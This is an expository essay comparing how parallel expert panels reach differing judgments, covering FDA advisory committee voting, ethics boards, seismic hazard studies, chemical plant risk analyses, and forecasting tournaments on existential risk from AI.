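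Until mid-2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one after another around the table, and could explain their votes as they went. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) quotes the member who had to vote first on the painkiller Vioxx in 1999: "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, at first by raising hands and later by pressing buttons, and have given their reasons only afterwards. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that the FDA worried that early votes might sway later ones, and that remarks during the vote might change what later members took the question to mean.

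Urfalino and Costa read the transcripts of six drug committees. Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 individual votes on drugs, and *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings on drugs and devices. All three studies found fewer unanimous votes after the change.

| Study | Years | Questions voted on | Unanimous before | Unanimous after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 2005–2009 | 121 | 45% | 36% |
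| Newham and Midjord | 1996–2014 | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* | 1999–2016 | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

The three studies share many of the same meetings, so they don't confirm the result independently. In the smallest, a fall of that size would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The largest adjusts for differences in the products, questions and members, which reduces the fall from 19 percentage points to 12.

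Lopsided votes remained common. In Urfalino and Costa's data, at least three-quarters of the members voted the same way on 26 of 38 questions (68%) before the change and 59 of 83 (71%) after it. Newham and Midjord found that the average majority fell only from 87% to 84%. Many committees that would once have been unanimous apparently now had one or two dissenters.

Small changes in how often members dissent cause larger changes in the share of unanimous votes, because a single dissenter prevents unanimity. If each of 11 members independently had a 7% chance of dissenting, 45% of votes would be unanimous. With a 10% chance, only 31% would be.

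### Why the votes alone can't reveal herding

A committee may vote 11 to 0 because its members copied the first few voters or because the drug was good. If each member independently has a 90% chance of voting for a drug with strong evidence behind it, any two neighbours at the table will vote the same way 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An informational cascade, in which members follow earlier votes, could produce the same rate of agreement.

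By the first vote, committee members have spent hours on the same data and heard one another's reasons, so their opinions may have converged even if nobody felt pressure to conform. The record doesn't show how they would have voted before the discussion.

A member who switches to the majority's side may not be herding. In 2005, a committee was voting on a label warning for the asthma drug formoterol when one member asked to change his no to a yes. He explained that his colleagues had now voiced the caveat that had made him vote no. The count went from 11–1 to 12–0, with one abstention, although his opinion seems to have stayed the same. Urfalino and Costa found 15 switched votes in their transcripts, most of them after renewed discussion or a second ballot.

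The order of votes is more informative than the total. If 11 members vote independently, each with the same probability of voting yes, and three vote no, those three noes will come in a row only about 5% of the time. Imitation produces runs of identical votes, but so does seating like-minded people together. The 2007 change helps distinguish the two causes, because members still sat in an order afterwards but could no longer hear their neighbours vote.

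Newham and Midjord found that members matched the preceding vote about 6 percentage points more often under the old rule, after adjusting for the type of question and member. They say this is consistent with herding but not conclusive evidence of it.

### A model of imitation

Newham and Midjord also built a structural model, a set of equations for how each member decides. They looked for the parameter values that made the observed votes most likely.

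In the model, every question has a correct answer that nobody can observe. All members start with the same probability that the answer is yes, and each then receives a private signal representing their own reading of the evidence. Some members base their votes only on the starting probability and their signal, while others also consider the votes they have heard. The estimates come from different features of the record.

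| Quantity | Main source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of yes | Share of yes votes on similar questions | 44% to 84% |
| Chance that a private signal misleads | Overall agreement, especially after 2007 | 20% |
| Probability a member requires before voting yes | How often members vote no across questions | 58% |
| Chance that a member heeds earlier votes | Exact sequence of votes before 2007 | 48% |

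Signals run roughly from 0, which favours no, to 1, which favours yes. With these estimates, a member who starts at 50% will vote yes if the signal is above 0.56. If earlier votes raise that starting point to 80%, any signal above 0.31 is enough. A member with a signal of 0.4 would therefore vote no alone but yes after those earlier votes, which Newham and Midjord call a herd vote.

Although 48% of members heed earlier votes, only an estimated 9% of the votes under the old rule were herd votes, because a member's own evidence usually points the same way as the votes already cast. Temporary members were more likely to heed earlier votes than regular ones (55% against 38%).

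A little herding can change vote totals a lot. When Newham and Midjord simulated committees that start out 80% confident of a yes, 43% of sequential votes were unanimous, compared with 29% of simultaneous ones. That 14-point gap is most of the 19-point gap in the real votes.

The estimate of 9% depends on a model that leaves out the reasons members could give with their votes under the old rule. If a cardiologist explained why a side effect was worse than it looked and the next member was convinced, the model would treat the second vote as a response to the first vote, not to the explanation. The model also assumes that errors in members' private signals are independent. If several members had misread the same trial, their agreement would make the signals look more precise than they were.

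### What else changed in 2007

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers another explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members who know they won't hear the others vote have more reason to find out beforehand what the others think. To measure how varied each discussion was, the paper uses software that places words with similar meanings close together, then calculates how widely the words in the transcript are scattered. By this measure, discussions became more varied after 2007. Members also divided the speaking time more equally, and the share of questions addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

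The wider discussion accounts statistically for about half of the adjusted fall in unanimity. The remaining effect, which would include any herding, is no longer distinguishable from zero, but it isn't distinguishable from the full original effect either, so the analysis doesn't rule out substantial herding. Newham and Midjord use votes from after 2007 as a guide to how members would have voted alone under the old rule. If discussions did change, those votes are an imperfect guide.

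Every committee switched at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its limits on members' financial ties to industry. The results held when the researchers looked only at the three years on either side of the change, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. A slow drift in membership or attitudes is therefore a less likely cause.

The change also ended the practice of voting with conditions attached. In 2005, a committee voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return to the market after its manufacturer withdrew it over safety concerns. Four of the 17 attached conditions, such as "Yes, but only for children." Urfalino and Costa argue that these members were answering a different question, and that a stricter count would have been 13 yes, 15 no and 4 conditional. The verdict could therefore have gone either way, depending on how the conditional votes were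 counted.

Some of the fall in unanimity may have nothing to do with influence, because a member who would once have said "yes, but" now has to press a button, and may press "no" or "abstain". In Urfalino and Costa's data, abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4% of individual votes. If they were spread at random over committees of 11, that would raise the share of committee votes with at least one abstention from 5% to 36%. Abstentions can't be the whole explanation, because Newham and Midjord counted only yes and no votes and still found a large fall. Urfalino and Costa (2015) conclude in a later chapter, *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, that researchers have underestimated the effect of abolishing oral voting.

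### Did the committees become more accurate?

More dissent is an improvement only if the advice gets better. Manufacturers or regulators later withdrew, for safety or efficacy reasons, 6 of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved under the old rule, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs that started without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. Committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so these declines did not come from rejecting more drugs.

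The newer drugs had spent less time on the market, so problems had less opportunity to emerge. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* adjusts for this and still finds a clear fall in new boxed warnings, but the fall in withdrawals could be due to chance. No one can count the good drugs that committees wrongly advised against, because patients seldom get to use them.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), another structural study of FDA committees, found that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate, but that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership does not always help. Members' influence on one another was probably not the problem with the old procedure. Following Urfalino and Costa's distinction, members should share their reasons, but each should reach a judgment before hearing anyone else's.

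### Seats and members

Seating is a second natural experiment if whoever draws up the plan ignores members' opinions. Newham and Midjord report that the chair and the committee's secretary decided the plan, and that a member's place in the voting order was unrelated to education or to being a regular member. The order could also reverse from one question to the next, so comparing the same person's early and late votes would control for differences between people, though not between questions.

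*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that, on the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005, members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority. If herding were the main influence, late voters would usually side with the majority. The pattern held even at meetings where everyone voted at once, so the order of speaking may matter as well as the order of voting. But the analysis covers only votes that had a minority, so it excludes the strongest cases of herding, which would have ended in unanimous votes.

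Votes also depend on who is on the panel. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, studied 49 meetings held under the new rule. Experts who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians had more than twice physicians' odds of voting against approval. Biostatisticians made up 16% of unanimous panels and 11% of divided ones, perhaps because they help settle disputes about data, or because the FDA invites more of them to a particular kind of case. Members who talked more were more likely to vote differently from the majority, though the transcripts can't show whether they talked more because they disagreed.

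FDA committee members now vote simultaneously, but those with doubts still sometimes vote unanimously. The National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* describes unanimous votes at meetings where many members had expressed reservations, and criticizes the FDA for sometimes seeming to pick members to get the answer it wants. The use of votes has also been questioned, and Eglovitch (2024), in *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*, reports that agency officials defended them as a way to make the committees' discussions clear. By then the FDA was consulting committees much less often. It did so for only 6% of the drugs it approved in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*.

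### The same research plan at many ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most research on people. It checks the risks, the consent form and the protection of participants, and can demand changes. When boards at different hospitals review the same study plan, they act as parallel panels, although their members are not assigned at random, as the members of Shekelle's medical panels were.

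The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes a 1982 test of how consistently ethics boards judge research. Goldman and Katz sent the same three research plans to the boards of 32 major universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards reviewed them. Each plan had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards reached different judgments, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms but did not consistently find the same faults in them.

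Ten boards did not take part, and those that did may have been unusually confident or diligent. The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design wasn't a board's job. If other boards took the same view, some of the approvals reflect different views of what a board should judge rather than different judgments of the design.

Later comparisons mostly come from researchers who needed real approvals. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes one involving a genetic study of cystic fibrosis by McWilliams and colleagues. Of 31 US boards, 24 gave the study a full review, while seven judged the risk minimal and used a quicker procedure. Two boards picked at random would have agreed 64% of the time, but if the first had judged the risk minimal, the second would have agreed only 20% of the time.

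The classifications varied even more in a trial of online teaching modules for medical students. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* reports that one of seven medical schools required a full board review, four allowed a quicker one, and two exempted the trial. Only a third of the possible pairs of schools chose the same classification.

Boards also ask for different changes. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012) describes a study by Green in which 76% of sites required at least one resubmission and 15% required three or more. Twelve sites asked for provisions that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. Getting the approvals took 4,680 hours of staff time.

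Yet boards often agree on whether a study can go ahead. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) followed a study of brain injuries at 66 centres in 18 countries. No board rejected it. Fourteen countries classed it as purely observational, France and Hungary classed it as interventional, and the Netherlands and Serbia used mixed labels. The first approval took one round of review in eight countries, two rounds in six countries and three rounds in the other four. The total wait ranged from one day at centres in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at a centre in the UK.

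*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* reports that all 14 hospitals in a US study approved the same plan without revisions, and that 13 of them had reviewed it independently. Such complete agreement may be underreported, because researchers have more reason to write about approvals that went badly.

*Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a review of this literature, found that boards given identical plans sometimes demanded different and even conflicting revisions, and that some decisions departed from federal guidance. It found the evidence good enough to show that review imposes a burden but too limited to show how large. Its one firmer finding was that sending a study to several local boards is likely to be burdensome.

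### When boards may legitimately differ

Local review may be intended to produce some of this variation. A board may know that patients at its hospital distrust researchers, or that a consent form will confuse people who speak another language at home. Countries also have different laws on research with unconscious patients, which matters for a study of brain injuries. Timmers and colleagues want more uniform rules but would leave room for local habits and moral values.

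Local values could explain why one board wants written consent where another accepts a click on a screen, but not why five sites in Green's study required doctors to sign a health-privacy form when the researchers weren't asking for any health information. If local values were the main cause of the differences, boards serving similar communities should agree with each other, and the same board should treat similar plans alike. Comparisons that send one plan to each board once can't test either prediction.

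The defence would also be weaker for many judgments about AI models. Communities may reasonably differ over how much risk to accept, but whether a model can guide an amateur through making a weapon is a factual question.

US policy has moved away from multiple reviews of the same study. IFP, a think tank, notes that multisite studies funded by the National Institutes of Health have had to use a single board since 2018. Independent boards, which don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A single review saves time and ends contradictory demands, but researchers no longer find out whether other boards would have disagreed.

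### Committees that can stop a trial

A data monitoring committee reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is running, usually when the doctors and patients don't know who is receiving which treatment. It can recommend stopping the trial if the treatment appears harmful, clearly effective or unlikely to show a benefit. Its deliberations are normally confidential, so outsiders can't study them as they have studied FDA transcripts. Stopping a trial also means that researchers never collect the data that would best show whether stopping was right.

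Checking trial data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a committee checks five times for a difference in deaths and stops whenever a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it will stop about 14% of trials in which the treatment makes no difference. Two standard rules bring that rate back to 5%. Pocock's rule uses the same stricter cutoff, about 1.6%, at every check. The O'Brien-Fleming rule uses an extremely strict cutoff at first and loosens it at each later check, reaching about 0.8% at the third.

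Suppose that at the third of five looks at a trial's data, more patients have died in the treated group, and a difference this large would arise by chance 1.2% of the time. Pocock's rule and the O'Brien-Fleming rule are both respectable, but a committee using the first would stop the trial and one using the second would continue.

Agreeing on a rule in advance removes that difference, but committees generally treat such rules as guides, and members can still disagree about how to interpret the results. In this example, if the treatment is as harmful as it has looked so far, a trial that ran to the end would have a 97% chance of crossing the final O'Brien-Fleming cutoff. If the treatment is harmless and the early deaths were bad luck, the chance is 43%. A member who already suspected the drug would give more weight to the 97% figure than one who had seen similar scares fade. Giving several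 committees the archived interim results of a finished trial would show how often such differences change the recommendation, and the trial's final results would help to show which committees had judged well.

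## Engineering teams that assessed the same hazard twice

If an FDA committee recommends a dangerous drug, the harm often emerges within a few years. Engineers who estimate how often a severe earthquake will shake a nuclear plant, or how often a chemical tank will burst, could wait thousands of years to learn whether they were right. Judgments about catastrophic AI risk have the same problem. A second team's assessment may be the only available check, and regulators and researchers have paid for one in a few cases.

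### Two earthquake studies of the same nuclear plants

An earthquake hazard study estimates how many times a year, on average, the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Analysts have to judge where earthquakes can start, how often they occur and how large they get, and how much the shaking weakens on its way to the site. Because large earthquakes are so rare in the eastern United States, even specialists don't understand well what causes them there, and hazard studies of the region depend heavily on expert judgment.

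In the 1980s, two groups made such estimates for nearly the same nuclear plants. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and covered all 69 sites in the region with operating plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organisation, covered most of the same sites. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes how each group used its experts.

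Livermore questioned many experts individually and combined their answers itself. Some judged where and how often earthquakes occur, while others weighted models of ground shaking. The laboratory deliberately minimized contact between experts and tried not to influence their choice of models. EPRI sorted its geoscientists into several teams and took one interpretation from each. It left ground shaking to a few analysts at one consulting company, who held workshops and then chose and weighted three models.

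Both groups published in 1989. *Imperfect science* (1997) reports that their median estimates generally agreed but their means differed significantly at most sites. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which also runs nuclear sites, addressed this gap in its *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992). For places with only one of the two studies, it recommended starting from that study's median and adjusting it by a factor of just 1.2.

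### One expert and the mean

Means are much more sensitive than medians to a single high estimate. In an invented example, five experts estimate that strong shaking will hit a site 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 times in a million years. The median is 3 and the mean is 22. Without the fifth expert, both are 2.5.

Uncertainty also raises the mean, even if nobody is an outlier. If the logarithm of the true frequency follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

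mean = median × e^(σ²/2).

Suppose two teams give the same median estimate, but one is about two-thirds sure that the truth is within a factor of 2.7 of it (σ = 1), while the other is about two-thirds sure that the truth is within a factor of 7.4 (σ = 2). The first team's mean is 1.6 times the median and the second's is 7.4 times the median, so the second team's mean is 4.5 times the first's, although the teams differ only in confidence. Such differences may help explain why the Livermore and EPRI medians were close while the means were not.

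Livermore also had an outlier, whom DOE's documents call attenuation expert 5. He built his model of ground shaking partly from Californian data, which may not apply in the east, where shaking has a different mix of frequencies. A consultancy that reviewed the results recommended leaving him out. DOE plotted the Livermore mean for the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina, with and without him.

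In the early 1990s, Livermore questioned its experts again. DOE reports that expert 5 changed his model. According to *Seismic Hazard Position Use Of LLNL AE5*, part of the same DOE standard, the experts on earthquake frequency also generally gave narrower uncertainty ranges. In draft results described by DOE (1992), the estimated mean frequency of fairly strong shaking at Savannah River fell by a factor of about 8. Several things changed at once, so this figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to expert 5. But some of it came from experts revising their own earlier answers, so a panel's judgment can change greatly even when its members stay the same.

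### What the review concluded

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993, with Budnitz as chair. It concluded that hazard studies differed for procedural rather than technical reasons. The experts in earlier studies had too little chance to question one another and saw too little of how their answers affected the results. Project leaders often decided in advance to weight everyone equally, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for the final estimate.

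This conclusion is a well-informed judgment, but the cause has not been demonstrated. The committee chose not to trace the errors in either study and drew on its members' experience, many past studies and its own workshops. It acknowledged that earlier comparisons had found no completely satisfactory explanation for the gap. According to a National Academies review, competent specialists had done the earlier work, which makes procedure a more plausible explanation than incompetence but doesn't rule out real scientific disagreement. Individual experts within each study had also differed significantly, according to NRC guidance.

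### The SSHAC method

The committee's method has four levels, and a study can use different levels for different questions. A simple, uncontroversial question may need only the first, while one that is complex, disputed and important to the result may justify the fourth.

| Level | How the study gathers expert views |
|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst reviews the literature and estimates the range of expert views |
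| 2 | The analyst also contacts researchers who hold particular positions |
| 3 | The analyst also brings those researchers together to debate |
| 4 | A facilitator runs a panel whose members each evaluate the evidence, then combines their judgments |

The method separates proponents, who argue for a particular model, from evaluators, who judge how credible each competing model is. The same person can do both jobs, but not at the same time. On one project that used these rules, organisers could remove an evaluator who backed only one theory. A third group, called resource experts, supplies specialist knowledge, such as a geologist's maps of nearby faults.

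At level 4, evaluators first give their own best estimates and say how uncertain they are. They then estimate what the whole community of specialists would conclude if everyone had seen the same evidence and joined the same discussions. The aim at every level is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of informed opinion. Panel members need to agree only on how much support each model deserves, not on which model is best.

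At the committee's workshops on ground shaking, experts chose different models when they had to pick one, but weighted the models very similarly when they could spread their support across several. A vote for the best model would have made them look much more divided than they were.

This aim also changes how the facilitator treats outliers. One expert in an earlier study was certain that the northwestern United States would have earthquakes of the highest intensity on the standard scale. On a panel of five, his view would get a fifth of the weight, but the committee would give it a hundredth if only one specialist in a hundred shared it. In the invented example of five experts, giving the fifth expert a weight of 1/100 and dividing the rest equally among the other four lowers the mean from 22 to 3.5.

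An expert with a rare view can still be right, like the first geologist to recognise a dangerous fault. The committee therefore calls experts outliers only if they can't support their view with solid data or reasoning, but the facilitator and the other panel members decide whether the support is solid. The method also doesn't correct an error that the whole profession shares, since an accurate picture of informed opinion will include it.

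### Whether later studies came closer

Livermore's means had generally been higher than EPRI's, so the revised results brought the two studies closer together. The revised results don't test the SSHAC method, which came later. As a test, the committee proposed that separate groups using the method should get "comparable" results, meaning that their ranges of uncertainty overlap. This test is easy to pass when uncertainty is large. If two studies were both as uncertain as the second team in the example above (σ = 2), their 90% ranges could overlap even if one median were 700 times the other.

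Later practice made a direct comparison harder. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a level 3 project that built a single model of earthquake sources for the region between 2008 and 2011. Analysts who start from that model will tend to agree about the sources, but only because they share its judgments. In 2012, according to NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*, the regulator asked every US nuclear plant to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard with current information. Any difference between those results and the 1980s estimates therefore reflects new evidence as well as new procedures.

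Without a second set of experts, researchers can still estimate how much a result depends on the first. McGuire (2012), in *Precision of Seismic Hazard Evaluations in Central and Eastern North America*, did this for major past studies with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the mean each time. With the five invented experts, a third of the redrawn panels would leave out the fifth expert and have a mean of 4 or less. About a quarter would include him at least twice and have a mean above 40. The bootstrap can't show how an expert with a view that nobody on the original panel held would have changed the result.

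### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

In an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems, coordinated by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra in Italy, several teams analysed the same system. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) note in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that the spread between the teams' estimates was significantly wider than the range of error each team gave for its own estimate. A client who hired just one team would therefore have had too much confidence in its answer.

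A later exercise at Ispra compared analyses of a chemical plant. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one participating firm planned to analyse the plant twice, once quickly with its software's default settings and once in detail. That would help separate differences between teams from differences in effort.

Lauridsen and colleagues report the results of the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries, including consultancies, research institutes and a safety regulator, independently analysed an ammonia storage plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a supply pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together and could ask its staff questions.

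Six teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. For some accidents, the highest estimate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The organisers then fixed several assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and how many hours a year it was in use, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the accidents.

| Accident | Teams' own assumptions | Common assumptions |
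|---|---|---|
| Rupture of the pipe from the ship terminal | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Failure of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The gap for the ship terminal's pipe came mostly from choices the teams made before calculating anything. They considered between 10 and 900 metres of pipe. Some assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year or less, and others assumed it was always in use. Across the five pipe accidents, using the same assumptions reduced the typical gap (the geometric mean) from about 370-fold to 18-fold.

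For the six accidents involving tanks and unloading arms, the typical gap didn't shrink, going from about 390-fold to 470-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining differences were basically 10-fold to 100-fold except for the truck unloading arm, but their own figures also show larger gaps for the ship unloading arm and the truck's tank. The teams still used different failure statistics, or different numbers from the same source, and considered different causes of failure.

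Teams that share assumptions can also end up agreeing on the answer to the wrong question. The organisers had every team analyse 10 metres of pipe, although the ship terminal was about 900 metres from the refrigerated tank. The new estimates were easier to compare, but a planner would still need to know how often the whole pipe would fail.

One team caused most of the disagreement about the truck unloading arm. Without its estimate, the gap would have been 40-fold instead of 14,000-fold. The team considered four ways the arm could fail, including a truck moving off by accident and a badly connected joint, but published failure rates existed for only one of them. It guessed the rates for the other three, and those guesses dominated its estimate. The exercise could not establish whether this estimate was far too high or the other teams had relied on statistics that left out common mistakes.

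The teams also disagreed about what would happen after an accident, partly because they understood the same words differently. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once. Others assumed that the surrounding concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that only part of the roof would break. For one set of weather conditions, their estimates of how far a deadly concentration would spread ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres.

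### Agreement on ranking

The six teams agreed much more on which accidents were most likely than on how likely they were. After the recalculation, all six ranked failure of the ship unloading arm first, but one team expected it about once in 125 years and another about once in 77,000 years. Someone deciding which equipment to improve first could have relied on any of the six teams.

Agreement about the least likely accident was less stable. All six teams initially ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident or close to it. When one team recalculated with the common assumptions, its estimate rose more than 600-fold, and the rupture became the fourth most likely accident on its list.

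The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong for each accident to happen, rather than estimating its frequency. It ranked failure of the ship unloading arm among the least likely accidents and rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely, the reverse of the other teams' initial ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues point out that counting safeguards is of little use without judging how good each one is. The six teams' agreement may therefore be partly due to their similar methods and overlapping data sources.

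A ranking also doesn't help decide whether a risk is acceptable, or whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. In France, planners set safety zones partly by how far a deadly concentration of gas could spread. For the rupture of a pressurised tank, one team's analysis implied a 570-metre zone and another's implied a 3,800-metre zone. Under a rule based on individual risk, the area where a permanent resident would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed each year had an average radius of 125 metres in one analysis and 1,310 metres in another.

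Very different estimates can lead to the same decision if they are all on the same side of the threshold. The organisers also had the teams estimate how many people an accident could kill, using an invented population that was unrealistically dense near the plant. For accidents with a yearly frequency of 1 in 100,000, the estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths. The Dutch limit was 10, so every team that made the calculation found the risk unacceptable.

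Experiments can settle some of these disagreements. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes how 21 teams, between 2021 and 2024, compared their models of escaping ammonia with gas concentrations measured in field trials from the 1980s and 1990s. Estimates of how often this plant's refrigerated tank would rupture ranged from once in 2 million years to once in 100 million, and a comparable test of those estimates would require records from a very large number of similar tanks.

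## Forecasting teams and expert exercises on AI risk

Researchers can test the effects of discussion much faster with forecasts than with hazard analyses of tanks and earthquakes. If forecasters predict whether two countries will sign a treaty by November, researchers will know in November who was right. Exercises on AI risk take their methods from forecasting tournaments, but most of their important questions won't resolve for decades.

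### Teams in geopolitical tournaments

Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, studied 982 people over two years of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The organisers randomly assigned people to forecast alone or in online teams of 12 to 15. One question was whether Afghanistan would sign a security agreement with the United States before 1 November 2014. Everyone gave a probability and could revise it daily until the question closed.

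The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. If Afghanistan signed, a forecast of 60% scored (1 − 0.60)² + (0 − 0.40)² = 0.32, and one of 85% scored 0.045. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The final score was the average over all the days the question was open, so being right early improved it.

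Ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than people who worked alone. Teams made up of the previous year's best forecasters did far better, but their members might have done just as well working alone. To check, Horowitz and colleagues compared people who had just qualified for a top team with people who had just missed, since the two groups were almost equally skilled. An invitation raised accuracy the following year by 0.265 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of forecasters' scores on a question. The analysis included people who declined the invitation, so the effect of joining was probably larger.

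That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because invited forecasters also got better teammates to copy, training in probability and perhaps more motivation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that some ordinary teams had training too, so training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also found that more cooperative teams, and teams that reasoned more explicitly about probabilities, were more accurate.

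The tournament removed many of the pressures to conform that laboratory experiments create. Teams had no appointed leader, and most members used pseudonyms. Each member entered a personal probability without having to agree on a joint forecast, and the team's score was the average of its members' scores. In DeGroot's averaging model, unequal influence helps if it goes to the more accurate members, and participants could identify them because they saw how accurate each teammate had been on earlier questions.

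Teams that forecast accurately also make similar forecasts, so regular scoring should reduce both error and how much the forecasts depend on which panel makes them. A panel on AI risk can't use scoring to learn whose judgment to follow on questions about 2100, whose outcomes aren't yet known.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people. About half were superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

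The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, explains the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Everyone first made private forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams, where they could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

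The organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. They also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say, because waiting until 2100 to check the forecasts wasn't practical.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.5% |
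| Human extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, by 2100 | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Year in which advanced AI arrives | 2060 | 2046 |

The two groups agreed about asteroids and other natural threats, where everyone can start from much the same historical record. Experts therefore don't give higher risk estimates for every danger. The groups also roughly agreed on when advanced AI would arrive, but gave very different probabilities that it would kill everyone.

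Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups. Their median forecasts for extinction from AI started at 0.5% and 6%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio only fell from 12 to about 8. Karger doesn't put much weight even on this change. It would be statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but the participants were talking to one another and following the same news about AI.

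Dropout may have contributed too. A reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the experts who left were more worried than those who stayed, the expert median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were unlikely to be embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

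Poor discussion could be another reason for the lack of convergence. In comments on the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then this participant had forgotten most of the original reasoning. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. The result therefore doesn't rule out that better discussion would have led to convergence.

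#### Differences between teams and samples

In the second stage, several teams of the same kind worked separately on the same questions, so they served as parallel panels. The headline medians pool all the superforecasters and all the experts in a field, so they don't show how much teams of the same kind differed. Comparing the teams' medians just before the merger and again afterwards would directly test whether discussion brought their forecasts closer together.

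Chance alone could produce large differences between teams. Suppose about two-thirds of superforecasters give a probability within a factor of 10 of the typical answer, and the organisers randomly assign them to teams of 12. Before any discussion, about half the pairs of teams would have medians that differed by more than a factor of two. Two teams with medians of 0.2% and 0.5% might therefore have similar members who reasoned equally well.

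How the institute recruited its participants could matter more. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement worry about AI causing human extinction. AI experts recruited elsewhere might have given a much lower median.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Karger notes that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to join. Three superforecasters told him they weren't interested in joining because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If other people declined for the same reasons, the tournament understated the gap between experts and superforecasters.

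The wording of a question can affect answers far more than the choice of forecasters, at least among the public. In a separate survey, several hundred people gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The researchers then showed them the probabilities of some rare events and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

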